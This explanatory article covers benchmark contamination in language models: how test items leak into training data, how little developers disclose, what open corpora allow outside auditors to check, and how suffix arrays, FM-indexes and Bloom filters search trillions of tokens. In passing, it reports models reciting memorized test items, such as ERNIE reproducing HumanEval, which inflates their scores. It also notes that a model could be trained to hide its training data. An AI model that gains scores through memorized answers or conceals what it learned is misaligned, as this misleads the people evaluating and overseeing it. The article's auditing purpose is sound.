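# What open pretraining corpora let outsiders find out about benchmark contamination, and what they cannot show

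## What is benchmark contamination, and who can check for it?

Benchmark contamination occurs when a language model's training data contains test items that are later used to score the model, or material that reveals those items. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, and developers and buyers compare models largely by their scores on published tests. If a test's questions and answers were in the training data, a high score may reflect memorized answers rather than ability. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) defines contamination as any leakage of evaluation data into training data. Some researchers prefer the more neutral term "train-test overlap".

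### Training and testing

A model learns from a corpus, the text its developer has gathered to train it. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training then adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model so that it predicts each token better from the ones before it.

Training happens in stages, starting with pretraining, which uses by far the most text, most of it from the web. For OLMo 2, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, pretraining took at least 90% of the computation. The smaller 7B model was trained on 3.90 of its 4.05 trillion tokens in that stage, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). Mid-training follows, using a smaller mix of higher-quality data. For the institute's next family, this mix was 100 billion tokens, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, partly through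 reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Each stage has its own data, so a test item can enter the training data at any stage.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, each a question or task with its answer. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from dozens of school and university subjects, GSM8K has grade-school arithmetic word problems, and HumanEval has 164 short programming problems. The score is usually the percentage of items the model gets right. The items stand in for all the problems of that kind that a user might bring, and they can only do so if the model has not seen them before. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) illustrates this with an exam on which two students both score 92%, one by reasoning through the questions and the other by having seen the answer key beforehand.

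Something like this seems to have happened with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the case. OpenAI reported strong results on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and said there was no contamination. GPT-4 later turned out to solve ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones that people tried. Ability alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap, though ten problems is a small sample and the newer ones may have been harder.

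Zhang and colleagues trace the difficulty to a change in who chooses the data. Before models were trained on web-scale text, the people who designed an evaluation generally specified both a training set and a separate test set. Now developers assemble their own training data, often without releasing it. Other people write the tests and put them online, and no one is responsible for keeping those tests out of the training data.

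### How test items reach a corpus

The simplest way for a benchmark to enter training data is for someone to upload it to a public repository, such as GitHub or the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, where a web crawler collects it. Zhang and colleagues name two other routes. Many benchmarks draw on material that was already public, such as Wikipedia articles. And anyone who tests a model through a company's online service sends the test items to that company, which may store them and train later models on them. Those items may never appear on the web, in which case a search of web text would not find them.

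Actual cases are more varied than this list. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a tool for searching very large text collections, traces individual matches back to the pages they came from:

| Benchmark | Where the test item turned up | Answer present? |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | The Art of Problem Solving website, which publishes the exams | Yes |
| MMLU | A website of multiple-choice questions in related fields | Yes |
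| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | A research paper that uses the question as an example | Yes, worded as a sentence |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | A blog post that quotes a sample question | No |
| SWE-bench (repairs to real software) | A website that records proposed code changes | No |
| GSM8K | A Hugging Face dataset built from GSM8K questions | No |

All of these can happen without bad intentions. The dataset in the last row tests whether models can spot mistakes, so its makers attached faulty solutions to GSM8K questions. It accounts for most of the GSM8K matches the search found. In the MMLU case, it isn't clear whether the website copied the question from the benchmark, the benchmark's makers copied it from the website, or both got it from somewhere else.

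Keeping a benchmark private prevents contamination through uploaded copies of the test, but not through other routes. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private clinical genomics test whose items come from published case reports. The test never leaks, but ordinary web crawls include the reports, so a model can answer by retrieving their contents.

### Who can look

The developer is best placed to check for contamination, because it holds the data for every stage, can remove suspected test material before training (decontamination), and can compare scores on benchmarks with and without the suspect items. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on a family of compact models, describes such a check. The developers searched the training data for runs of words that also appeared in the benchmarks, and separately for passages of similar meaning. They then built cleaned versions of the benchmarks, and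 on most of them the model's score changed by no more than 2.5 points.

A reader has to take that figure on trust, because nobody without the data can repeat the search. The developer also chooses the matching rule and has a stake in the result. Ravaut and colleagues suggest that a few percentage points on a popular benchmark could be worth dozens of millions of dollars. *Gaperon* (2025), the report on an English-French model suite, also complains that outsiders "can only *trust*" the developers of models with closed data to keep test items out.

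Developers sometimes publish unwelcome findings. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to open-source software that it had helped create. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models over 15 turns per task: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced the original human-written repair, or the exact wording of the task, for at least some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the solutions, so OpenAI used another model to check, in the strongest cases, that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All the published evidence came from how the models behaved, even for OpenAI's own model, so an outsider could have gathered the same kind of evidence about what was in the training data.

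An outsider who has only the model has to work this way. The available methods, which include statistical tests on the probabilities a model assigns to words, depend on whether the model can be downloaded whole or returns only text. The most direct evidence is a model reciting test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four downloadable models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. A test item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any options or context, and the reference answer, none of which had been in its input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced 96.3% of HumanEval and 85.4% of OpenbookQA this way. In one programming problem it reproduced the misspelling "examble" from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base produced 9.1% of HumanEval and no complete OpenbookQA item.

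It's hard to see how a model could write out most of a benchmark, including its typing errors, without having trained on it. Failure to recite a benchmark is much weaker evidence that the model didn't train on it. A model may have trained on an item without being able to recite it, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer could train a model not to reveal its data. Even a successful recitation doesn't show which web page or dataset the item came from, or at which stage of training it entered.

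An outsider with the data can search for the benchmark item itself, read the surrounding page, and see whether the answer is there too. They can also choose the matching rule and publish the search so that others can repeat it with a different one. This kind of third-party audit, meaning a check by people who did not build the model, depends on the developer only for a complete release of the data. Zhang and colleagues warn that public reports often don't record which datasets were used in which training stage, and that developers may not track this well internally either. Most well-known models have no data release at all, which is why the disclosure form that Angulo and colleagues designed for benchmark scores accepts "unknown" as an entry.

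### How many developers report it

Zhang and colleagues examined the flagship models of 30 developers, counting results published before September 2024. A model passed if its training data were public, or if its developer had published figures for the overlap between training and test data and clearly described the method. Nine models passed. Four had public training data (Pythia, OLMo, RedPajama-INCITE and StarCoder 2), and the developers of the other five (GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Writer's Palmyra and Apple Intelligence) had published an analysis or described their filtering. The standard was low, since the study did not judge the quality of the methods, and three of the nine passed only after the researchers contacted their developers.

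The available surveys show no improvement since then. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure. Twelve published capability evaluations, but none adequately disclosed the overlap between those evaluations and the training data, not even IBM, which earned 95 of the 100 points. OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer had all passed in the earlier study but got no credit in this one for newer models. Part of the difference may be due to the criteria, and the index leaves out non-profits such as the Allen Institute, so the two results don't show a clear trend.

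The August 2026 audit by Angulo and colleagues covers a wider range of documents: developers' reports on their own models, papers that introduce benchmarks, and third-party evaluations. Coders recorded what each of 38 documents disclosed about the first capability score in its text. Only 21% of the documents addressed whether the test items themselves might be in the training data, and only 5% reported this fully. These figures are rough, because the two coders agreed on this point for 69% of the documents in the main round, and half the sample came from seven organisations. New reporting formats may not help much either. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for documenting evaluations, records contamination only as free text, which does not count towards a card's completeness.

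### Errors in a check

A search for contamination can make two kinds of error, whoever runs it. Suppose a benchmark has 100 test items, 20 of which are in the corpus, and a search marks 18 items as contaminated. Fifteen of these are in the corpus. The other three are false positives, which matched only because they contain a common phrase. The five contaminated items that the search missed are false negatives. The search's recall, the share of contaminated items it found, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The dirty rate, the share of the benchmark it marked, is 18%, which happens to be close to the true 20% even though the search got eight items wrong.

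False positives are common but fairly easy to rule out by reading the matches. In *SRPO* (2026), a paper on a method for training models to reason, a search for shared runs of eight tokens flagged three of the 500 items in a mathematics benchmark, but all three matches were stock phrases such as "find the value of x such that". *Infini-gram mini* reports that the quiz question "Where do you buy vegetables?" matched a line in an unrelated dialogue.

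False negatives produce no matches for an auditor to read. To measure recall, an auditor has to know independently which test items the corpus contains, for instance by having planted them, and nobody knows this for a real corpus. The recitation results show how much a strict rule can miss. HumanEval+ has largely the same problems as HumanEval, with more thorough tests and rewritten reference solutions. By the rule in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaks 96.3% of HumanEval but only 6.1% of HumanEval+, most likely because the model recites the older solutions and the rule counts only matches to the new ones. A corpus search has the same weakness when the training text contains a translation or paraphrase of a test item.

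### Presence and effect

An audit has to distinguish whether a test item is in the training data from whether its presence raised the score, because an item can be present without raising it. The blog post with the GPQA question did not include the answer, and the altered GSM8K dataset gave wrong answers. A model that could recite an item's answer may also be able to solve the item without doing so.

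*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tries to measure the effect of leakage by rescoring each model with every recited item marked wrong. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models. But this rescoring assumes that the model could not have solved any of the recited items without leakage. The 16.6-point drop is therefore the most that its correct answers on those items can have contributed to the average. How much of that contribution comes from leakage depends on how many of the items the model would have solved anyway, which neither a recitation nor a match in a corpus can show.

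## How much of a model's training data can an outsider see?

Most developers who release a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, do not release its training data. Anyone can download and run one of these open-weight models, but outsiders cannot search the text it learned from. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored the pretraining documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.2 criteria on average, and the 14 releases with open data and code met 16.1. Part of that gap arises because the study used open data and code both to define the groups and to award points. Of the open-weight releases, 23 stated the size of their corpus, but only five adequately explained how the developer had acquired it, and none gave enough detail for an outsider to rebuild it.

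Newer releases often disclose less. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases from the same family, and the disclosure score fell in 11 pairs and rose in six. DeepSeek's score dropped from 6 to 3 over six releases. Meta's report on the first Llama model listed its data sources and the share of training that each supplied, but its later reports give only broader descriptions. Some scores may have dropped only because a developer didn't repeat a description that still held. An auditor can't tell when this is the case, so can't rely on an old report for a new model.

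### What each kind of release lets an auditor claim

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model trained on a particular GSM8K question. If the developer has only described its sources, the auditor can say little more than that the question might have been in the data. These descriptions often list Common Crawl, a public archive that held about 250 billion web pages in late 2023 (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*). Developers filter this archive heavily, and an outsider can't tell from its name alone which pages they kept.

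A recipe, which lists the exact datasets and the amount taken from each, is more useful. *Placement Is Free, Composition Is Not* (2026) gives one for a Korean model, Aether-7B, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives the data mixture for every training stage of a model trained on AMD chips. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) gives a recipe for a model called Soofi S that also states how many times the developers repeated each dataset. With a recipe, the auditor can download and search the named datasets and, if the GSM8K question turns up, claim that it is in a dataset the developer reports using. The auditor also has to check the repeat counts, because Soofi S's recipe lists large pools of medium-quality web text that the developers considered but left out, marked with a count of zero. An auditor who searched everything on the list would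 report matches in text that was not used to train the model.

If the developer releases the corpus itself, an auditor doesn't have to reconstruct it and can quote the page where a benchmark question appears. This shows that the question is in the released text, but whether the model was trained on it, and how many times, depends on how the developer sampled that text.

A few developers also release the sampled text in the order used for training. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, distributes the Pile, its 2020 corpus, in the shuffled form it used for its Pythia models. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trained small models on this version. *OLMo* (2024), the report on the Allen Institute's first model family, came with tools for looking up the text used at each training step and with more than 500 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved every 1,000 steps. The auditor can therefore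 find out when and how often the model was trained on the GSM8K question, and can compare the last checkpoint before that step with the first one after it. A jump in performance on that question but not on similar ones would suggest that training on it helped, although the model was also trained on a great deal of other text in the same 1,000 steps.

A pretraining corpus is only part of the training data, because the models people use have also been through mid-training and post-training. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the data for those stages too for its OLMo 3 family, including a long-context stage that trains the model on longer documents. The post-training collection, Dolci, contains worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems for reinforcement learning. Only a release like this lets an auditor say that a search covered all the data the developer reports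 using. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* page rates the data for the base model (the model before post-training) separately from the data for the finished model, and lists the exact datasets behind one OLMo 3.1 model.

### The main open corpora

The table gives sizes in tokens where possible and otherwise in bytes. A token of English text is roughly four bytes, but the number of tokens depends on the software that splits the text, so small differences between entries mean little. ODC-By and CC BY are licences that let people reuse data if they credit the source. They usually cover the collection, and authors keep whatever rights they hold in the individual texts.

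| Corpus | First release | Size | Licence or access | Models trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2019 | About 156 billion tokens | ODC-By | T5 |
| The Pile | 2020 | 825 GiB | Original download gone since 2023; Pythia's shuffled version available | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia |
| RedPajama (version 1) | 2023 | 1.2 trillion tokens | Terms vary by source | RedPajama-INCITE |
| Dolma | 2023 | 3 trillion tokens | ODC-By | OLMo |
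| FineWeb | 2024 | About 15 trillion tokens | ODC-By | SmolLM (educational subset) |
| DCLM-baseline | 2024 | About 4 trillion tokens | CC BY | DCLM-7B; OLMo 2, as its main web source |
| Common Pile | 2025 | 8 TB | Public-domain and openly licensed text | Comma |
| Dolma 3 (pretraining) | 2025 | 9.31 trillion tokens in the pool, about 6 trillion in the mix | ODC-By | OLMo 3 |
| Dolma 3 Dolmino (mid-training) | 2025 | 2.19 trillion tokens in the pool, 100 billion in the mix | ODC-By | OLMo 3 |
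| Dolci (post-training) | 2025 | Separate sets for each model type and training method | Public download | OLMo 3 |
| GPT-NL Public Corpus | April 2026 | About 523 billion tokens | CC BY | Built for the Dutch GPT-NL project |
| MultiSynt/MT | July 2026 | About 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages | CC0 (no conditions) for the database | Soofi S, in part |
| Soofi S mixture | July 2026 | About 26.7 trillion tokens read | Recipe; one licensed source withheld | Soofi S |
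| The Stack v3 | 2026 | 113.7 TB of code | ODC-By, plus each project's own licence | A general resource for code models |
| Olmicro data | November 2026 | Up to 5.27 trillion tokens read per model | Public download | Olmicro |

The 2026 releases differ in what they add for an auditor. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper et al., 2026) includes 36 billion tokens of Dutch that no other pretraining corpus contains. Nearly all the rest is English text and code from existing collections, so searching it will partly repeat earlier searches. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) consists of machine translations of 155 million English documents and keeps an identifier for each original page, which would let an auditor trace a translated passage back to the English. On 30 November, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five small base models with 1,707 checkpoints between them.

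Auditing is also one reason Ai2 changed Dolma's licence. Ai2's *Making a switch* explains that researchers had used the corpus in unexpected ways, including to predict which data closed models might have been trained on, and that the original licence was too rigid for such uses.

### When the corpus is not what the model read

In the table, a "pool" is all the cleaned text the developers considered, and a "mix" is what they drew from it for training. For OLMo 3, Ai2 sorted web pages by topic and quality, then repeated the best ones and dropped the worst. In one example in the *Olmo 3* report, the developers discard the bottom 40% of pages and use the top 5% seven times. A GSM8K question that occurs once in the pool could therefore have been used in training seven times or not at all.

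The mix can also contain more text than the model trained on. Ai2's *Bolmo Mix* holds 172.7 billion tokens, but the Bolmo models trained on only about 39.3 billion of them. If the developers drew that text at random, a question that occurs once in the mix had less than a one-in-four chance of being included. Similarly, Soofi S's long-context stage used about 53% of the text prepared for it.

The differences between the pool and the mix matter less when an auditor searches the pool and finds nothing. If the mix came entirely from the pool, text absent from the pool was also absent from the mix. This reasoning fails for samples. Ai2 publishes a 150-billion-token version of its pretraining mix for inexpensive experiments, about 2.5% the size of the full mix. Finding no match in that sample is weak evidence that the text is absent from the rest.

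Even with a full release, an outsider can easily pick the wrong dataset. Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* page directs readers to one 6-trillion-token mix for both sizes of OLMo 3. The European Open Source AI Index lists a separate 5.5-trillion-token mix for the larger model, which agrees with the pretraining length that *Olmo 3* reports for that model.

### Links, versions and withdrawals

Some releases link to part of their text instead of including it. The Dolma 3 repository holds only two of the pool's six sources, the web pages and the scientific PDFs. It links to other repositories for the code, the mathematical web pages, the arXiv papers and the encyclopedia text. Those four sources make up about 2% of the pool, but they are likely places to find copies of programming and mathematics problems. The Stack v2, an earlier version of the code collection in the table, was even harder to search because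 it supplied only an identifier for each file. Users had to fetch the contents one by one from online storage, as Chinglin pointed out in *How to download the dataset in bulk?*, a post on the dataset's page. Hugging Face's *stack-v3-full* now includes the contents.

A dataset's contents can change under the same name after a model has trained on it. Programmers can ask Hugging Face to remove their code from The Stack v3, and later patch releases omit it, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*. *Dolma* (2024) mentions a follow-on version, 1.7, which produced better models than the original, so "trained on Dolma" doesn't specify which version was used. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found items from the logic benchmark ZebraLogic in OLMo 3's post-training data, and the OLMo team then fixed the error. Anyone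 who wants to know what the original model was trained on needs the files from before the fix.

Soofi S's developers used a pre-release version of one German web corpus, so an outsider who downloads the published version may not get quite the same text. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss model family, addresses this by listing reproducible versions of all the family's training datasets, with their licences.

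Copyright complaints have led to the removal of whole sections of open corpora. About an eighth of the Pile was Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 books copied from a pirate site. Its host took it down in August 2023 after a complaint from the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group. The book section of RedPajama, which also contained Books3, later became unavailable too. Models trained on the full Pile are still in use, so an auditor has to check whether a copy of the Pile includes Books3. If it doesn't, searching it can't rule out that those models were trained on a test item drawn from one of the missing books, such as a reading-comprehension passage.

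Other developers never had the right to share some of their data. Soofi S trained on a licensed archive of 193 million articles from German newspapers and trade magazines. The articles supplied 1.3% of the text prepared for its main pretraining phase, and the developers publish only statistics about them. They estimate that outsiders can rebuild about 99% of the mixture. They also note that definitions of open-source AI differ on such cases. The Open Source Initiative accepts training data that a developer documents but can't share, while stricter European proposals require every token to be redistributable. The missing 1% probably matters little for most benchmarks, but it could matter a great deal for a test built from German news.

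### Missing stages and borrowed models

A developer can release its whole pretraining corpus and still keep its post-training data private. An auditor can then check only the base model for contamination, although the published scores usually belong to the finished model. The ZebraLogic items, for example, were in the reinforcement learning data, so a search of the pretraining corpus alone would have missed them. *Apertus 1.5* releases its instruction data and the preference pairs built from it, as OLMo 3 does. The name of a training stage also doesn't reliably indicate what data it contains. Soofi S's developers put instruction-style exercises into pretraining, where they made up 3.5% of the first phase and 8.5% of the second.

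The opposite gap arises when a developer starts from someone else's model. Much open research on reinforcement learning does this, according to *Olmo 3*. The researchers publish every problem they used, but the base model comes from a company that hasn't disclosed its pretraining or mid-training data. If a benchmark was already in that data, a search of the published problems won't find it. *Olmo 3* connects this to the finding that rewards unrelated to the correct answer improved benchmark scores as much as correct rewards did. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test items in mid-training, and reinforcement learning only brought out the memorized answers. Ai2 therefore built a set of reinforcement learning problems for its own base model and removed those that overlapped with that model's earlier training data. Outsiders can check that step because they have both datasets.

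### The EU's public summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of the content they trained on, even if they keep the data itself closed. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of this summary. The summary covers every stage from pretraining to post-training, which is more than most open corpora cover. But it contains no training text, so an auditor cannot search it for benchmark questions.

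The form also isn't detailed enough to show indirectly whether a model was trained on a benchmark. For scraped web pages, a company must list the domains that supplied the most content, generally the top 10%. Smaller companies can stop at the top 5% or at 1,000 domains. The Art of Problem Solving website, where *Infini-gram mini* found an AIME 2024 problem, might appear on such a list. That would show that the company used content from the site, but not whether the exam page was included. Companies must name large public datasets, but a company that trained directly on a benchmark would probably not have to name it, because benchmarks are so small compared with pretraining corpora. For user data, which could include test items that people typed into a chatbot, companies have to provide only minimal information. They don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources, and they report the overall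 amount of data as one of three very broad ranges.

The Commission chose this level of detail deliberately. The law requires a summary that is "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed, mainly so that copyright holders and others can exercise their rights. The Commission also wanted to protect trade secrets. It recommends that companies tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they used content from a particular domain. A benchmark's creators could ask about their own website, but companies can refuse to answer, and a yes would confirm only that the company used content from that domain, not that it used the benchmark itself.

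*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five public summaries of training content by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major provider. The Commission could not enforce the requirement until 2 August 2026, and providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office will check whether companies have filled in the form correctly, but not whether they trained on any specific content.

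## How can trillions of words be searched?

The simplest way to search a corpus is to read all of it and compare every passage with the query. DCLM-baseline, the main web source for OLMo 2, holds 16.7 terabytes of text. The disks rented for *Infini-gram mini* read at most 1.2 gigabytes a second, so each search would take nearly four hours. Searching Common Crawl, which has about a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of text, would take more than nine days. Extra machines could share the work, but together they would still have to read the whole corpus.

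One pass over the corpus can search for many strings at once, so scanning is reasonable for a developer who wants to check a fixed list of benchmarks before training. It suits outside auditors less well, because each new benchmark or matching rule requires another pass. Auditors also need many searches, because they usually cut each test item into short overlapping strings and search for every one. If each item yields 30 strings, a benchmark of 1,000 items needs 30,000 searches.

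Software reads the corpus once and builds an index of where strings occur. It then answers each query from a small part of the index, without rereading the corpus.

### Suffix arrays

A suffix of a text is everything from some position to the end. The suffixes of "banana" include "nana", "ana" and "a". The table lists them all in alphabetical order, with "#" marking the end of the text and sorting before every letter. Only the FM-index, described below, uses the last column.

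| Row | Position in the text | Suffix | Letter just before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | # | a |
| 2 | 6 | a# | n |
| 3 | 4 | ana# | n |
| 4 | 2 | anana# | b |
| 5 | 1 | banana# | # |
| 6 | 5 | na# | a |
| 7 | 3 | nana# | a |

The suffix array is the column of positions: 7, 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. It doesn't need to contain the suffixes themselves, because software can read each one from the text.

Suppose the query is "ana". Each occurrence is the start of a suffix, and sorting puts those suffixes in neighbouring rows. The software starts in the middle, at row 4, and finds "anana", which matches. It then looks for the edges of the matching block. Row 2 ("a") sorts before the query and row 3 ("ana") matches, so the block starts at row 3. Rows 5 and 6 sort after the query, so the block ends at row 4. The query therefore occurs twice, at positions 4 and 2, and the occurrences overlap.

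This method is called binary search. Each comparison halves the number of rows left to consider, so a corpus twice as long needs only one more comparison. Searching a trillion positions takes about 40 comparisons, since 2 to the power of 40 is about 1.1 trillion.

*Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search engine that applies this method to pretraining corpora. It sorts tokens instead of letters, storing each token in two bytes and its position in five. The index for RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens fills 10 terabytes and took about two days to build on one machine with 128 processors, according to the lead developer's dissertation, *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025). Counting how often a string appears in RedPajama takes about 20 milliseconds, whether the string is five tokens long or 1,000. Length makes little difference because a computer fetches data from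 disk in blocks of about 4,000 bytes, and fetching a block takes much longer than comparing the text within it.

The same lookup gives the position of every match, and a separate list of document boundaries lets the software retrieve the document containing each match. The software can also find documents that contain two strings, such as a test question and its answer. If a developer adds documents to a corpus or withdraws them, an auditor can index only those documents and add their count to the original count or subtract it.

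### The FM-index

A suffix array takes more space than the text it indexes, mostly because of the positions it stores. The FM-index discards most of these positions and compresses the text. Ferragina and Manzini published it in 2000, and biologists use it to search genomes.

It starts from the last column of the table, "annb#aa". This is the Burrows-Wheeler transform of "banana", which contains the same letters sorted by the text that follows them. The first letters of the sorted suffixes, read down the table, are "#aaabnn". Copies of the same letter appear in the same order in both strings, because both order them by the text after the letter. The second "n" in "annb#aa" is therefore the same "n" of "banana" as the second "n" in "#aaabnn". This correspondence, called last-to-first mapping, lets the software move one letter back through the text.

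To find "ana", the software works backwards from the last letter of the query:

1. **"a"**: Rows 2 to 4 begin with "a".
2. **"na"**: The letters before those rows are "n", "n" and "b". The two "n"s are the first and second in the transform, so they lead to the first and second rows that begin with "n", which are rows 6 and 7.
3. **"ana"**: The letters before rows 6 and 7 are both "a". They are the second and third "a" in the transform, so they lead to the second and third rows that begin with "a", which are rows 3 and 4.

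The suffix array gave the same two rows. In general, a letter c in row i of the transform leads to row C(c) + rank(c, i). Here C(c) is the number of letters in the text that sort before c, and rank(c, i) is the number of times c occurs in the first i rows of the transform. For the "n" in row 3, this gives 5 + 2 = 7.

The search so far has used neither the original text nor any positions. To locate the matches, the index stores a sample of the positions, such as those for rows 1, 4 and 7. Row 4 gives position 2 directly. Row 3 has no stored position, but the "n" before it leads to row 7, which is at position 3, so row 3 must be one letter later, at position 4. The software can recover a whole passage by stepping back in the same way, one letter at a time, so the index doesn't need a separate copy of the text.

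*Infini-gram mini* keeps one position in 32 and a sparser table used to start reading at a chosen place in the text. It compresses the transform to about 26% of the corpus size by giving common characters shorter codes. The stored positions bring the total to 44%.

The smaller index makes searches slower. An FM-index search takes a step for every character of the query, and each step reads from scattered places on the disk. On DCLM-baseline, *Infini-gram mini* takes 0.4 seconds to count a 10-character string, 1.7 seconds for 50 characters and 25 seconds for 1,000. Recovering a 3,000-character passage takes about 4.5 seconds. A 100-character query on the Pile takes *Infini-gram mini* 696 milliseconds, compared with 13 for infini-gram.

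These delays add up over an audit. Thirty thousand searches for 50-character strings, run one after another on DCLM-baseline, would take more than 14 hours, compared with ten minutes at infini-gram's 20 milliseconds each. To save time, *Infini-gram mini* cut the larger benchmarks it checked for contamination to 1,000 items. The FM-index is also impractical for finding documents that contain both a question and its answer, because the software would have to locate every match for each string.

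### Inverted indexes and Bloom filters

An inverted index lists the documents that contain each word, like the index at the back of a book. To search for "the dog bit the man", the software finds the documents that appear in the lists for all four different words. The lists alone can't distinguish this sentence from "the man bit the dog". An index can also record each word's position to check the order, but this takes more space. Searches also slow down as the corpus grows. The time depends on how often the rarest word in the query occurs (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026, *SoftMatcha 2*), so a question made up entirely of common words is slow to find.

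Elasticsearch, a widely used commercial search engine, uses inverted indexes. *What's In My Big Data?* (WIMBD, 2023) combined it with counting tools to study open corpora, and used the search engine to look for benchmark contamination. Elasticsearch can also rank documents by how many of the query's words they share. This can find a slightly altered test question that an exact search would miss, but it also returns unrelated pages on the same subject.

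A Bloom filter stores much less. It is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a string, software runs it through several hash functions, which are formulas that turn any string into a number, and sets the bits at those numbers to 1. For "banana", it might add the three-letter strings "ban", "ana" and "nan". To check whether "ana" was added, it computes the same numbers and looks at those bits. If any bit is 0, the string was never added. If all are 1, it probably was, but other strings may have set those bits.

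The chance of such a false positive is about (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k, where n is the number of stored strings, m the number of bits and k the number of hash functions. With ten bits per string and seven hash functions, the chance is about 0.8%. If an auditor checks 30 strings from a question that isn't in the corpus, at least one will seem to match roughly 22% of the time. A rule that requires most of the 30 to match would almost never give a false alarm, provided the errors are independent.

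Data Portraits, a 2023 tool for recording what a training corpus contains, uses Bloom filters. These let outsiders test whether a string is present without downloading the corpus, but they can't retrieve the document it came from, so outsiders can't see whether a benchmark question appears with its answer. The filters also work only for strings of the length their makers chose.

A developer can also put a benchmark into a small Bloom filter and check the corpus against it in one pass. *Infini-gram* used a tool of this kind, the Big Friendly Filter, to remove documents that overlapped with evaluation text. The filter discarded a document if at least 80% of its 13-grams (runs of 13 consecutive words or tokens) were in that text. This removed 0.08% of RedPajama's 931 million documents and 0.6% of the Pile's 211 million.

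### Storage and building time

*Infini-gram mini* compares its index with the largest earlier index of each type. The suffix automaton in the first row is a network whose paths spell out every string in the corpus.

| Type of index | System | Index size as a multiple of the corpus | Text indexed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix automaton | Rusty-DAWG | About 29 | 1.3 TB |
| Suffix array | infini-gram | About 6 | 12 TB |
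| Inverted index | Elasticsearch, in WIMBD | About 2 | 35 TB |
| FM-index | infini-gram mini | 0.44 | 83 TB |

The multiple of 6 overstates the size of infini-gram's index. It matches a suffix array that stores a five-byte position for every byte of text, plus the text itself, but infini-gram stores only one position per token. Liu gives the index as 3.5 times the size of the tokenised corpus, which is smaller than the raw text. When Yoneda and colleagues indexed FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, with infini-gram, 6.7 terabytes of text produced a 9.9-terabyte index, about 1.5 times the size of the corpus. By that measure, infini-gram mini's index is about a third the size of infini-gram's, whereas the multiple of 6 implies a fourteenth.

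That saving still matters for very large collections. *Infini-gram mini* first indexed 46 terabytes, which took one machine with 128 processors about 50 days. By the paper's fourth version, the total was 83 terabytes, split into 137 pieces called shards. This took 99 machine-days, though 137 machines working at once could have finished in 19 hours. The paper estimates that indexing all of Common Crawl would take 1,500 shards and 1,200 machine-days. At the same compression, the index would fill about 440 terabytes.

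Yoneda and colleagues got less favourable results for infini-gram mini. Their own tool, SoftMatcha 2, is mainly for finding inexact matches but also does exact search. They ran all three systems on a machine with 128 processors, using subsets of FineWeb-Edu and the full 1.4 trillion tokens. The lookup times below are 95th percentiles, meaning that 95% of searches were at least this fast.

| Test | SoftMatcha 2 | infini-gram | infini-gram mini |
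|---|---|---|---|
| Building the index, 1.4 trillion tokens | 53.8 hours | 61.2 hours | Timed out |
| Index size, 1.4 trillion tokens | 21.6 TB, with text | 9.9 TB | None built |
| Exact lookup, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.34 ms | 11.05 ms | None possible |
| Exact lookup, 8.6 billion tokens, after earlier searches | 0.35 ms | 8.31 ms | 32.89 ms |
| Exact lookup, 8.6 billion tokens, with memory cleared | 0.87 ms | 8.65 ms | 238.98 ms |

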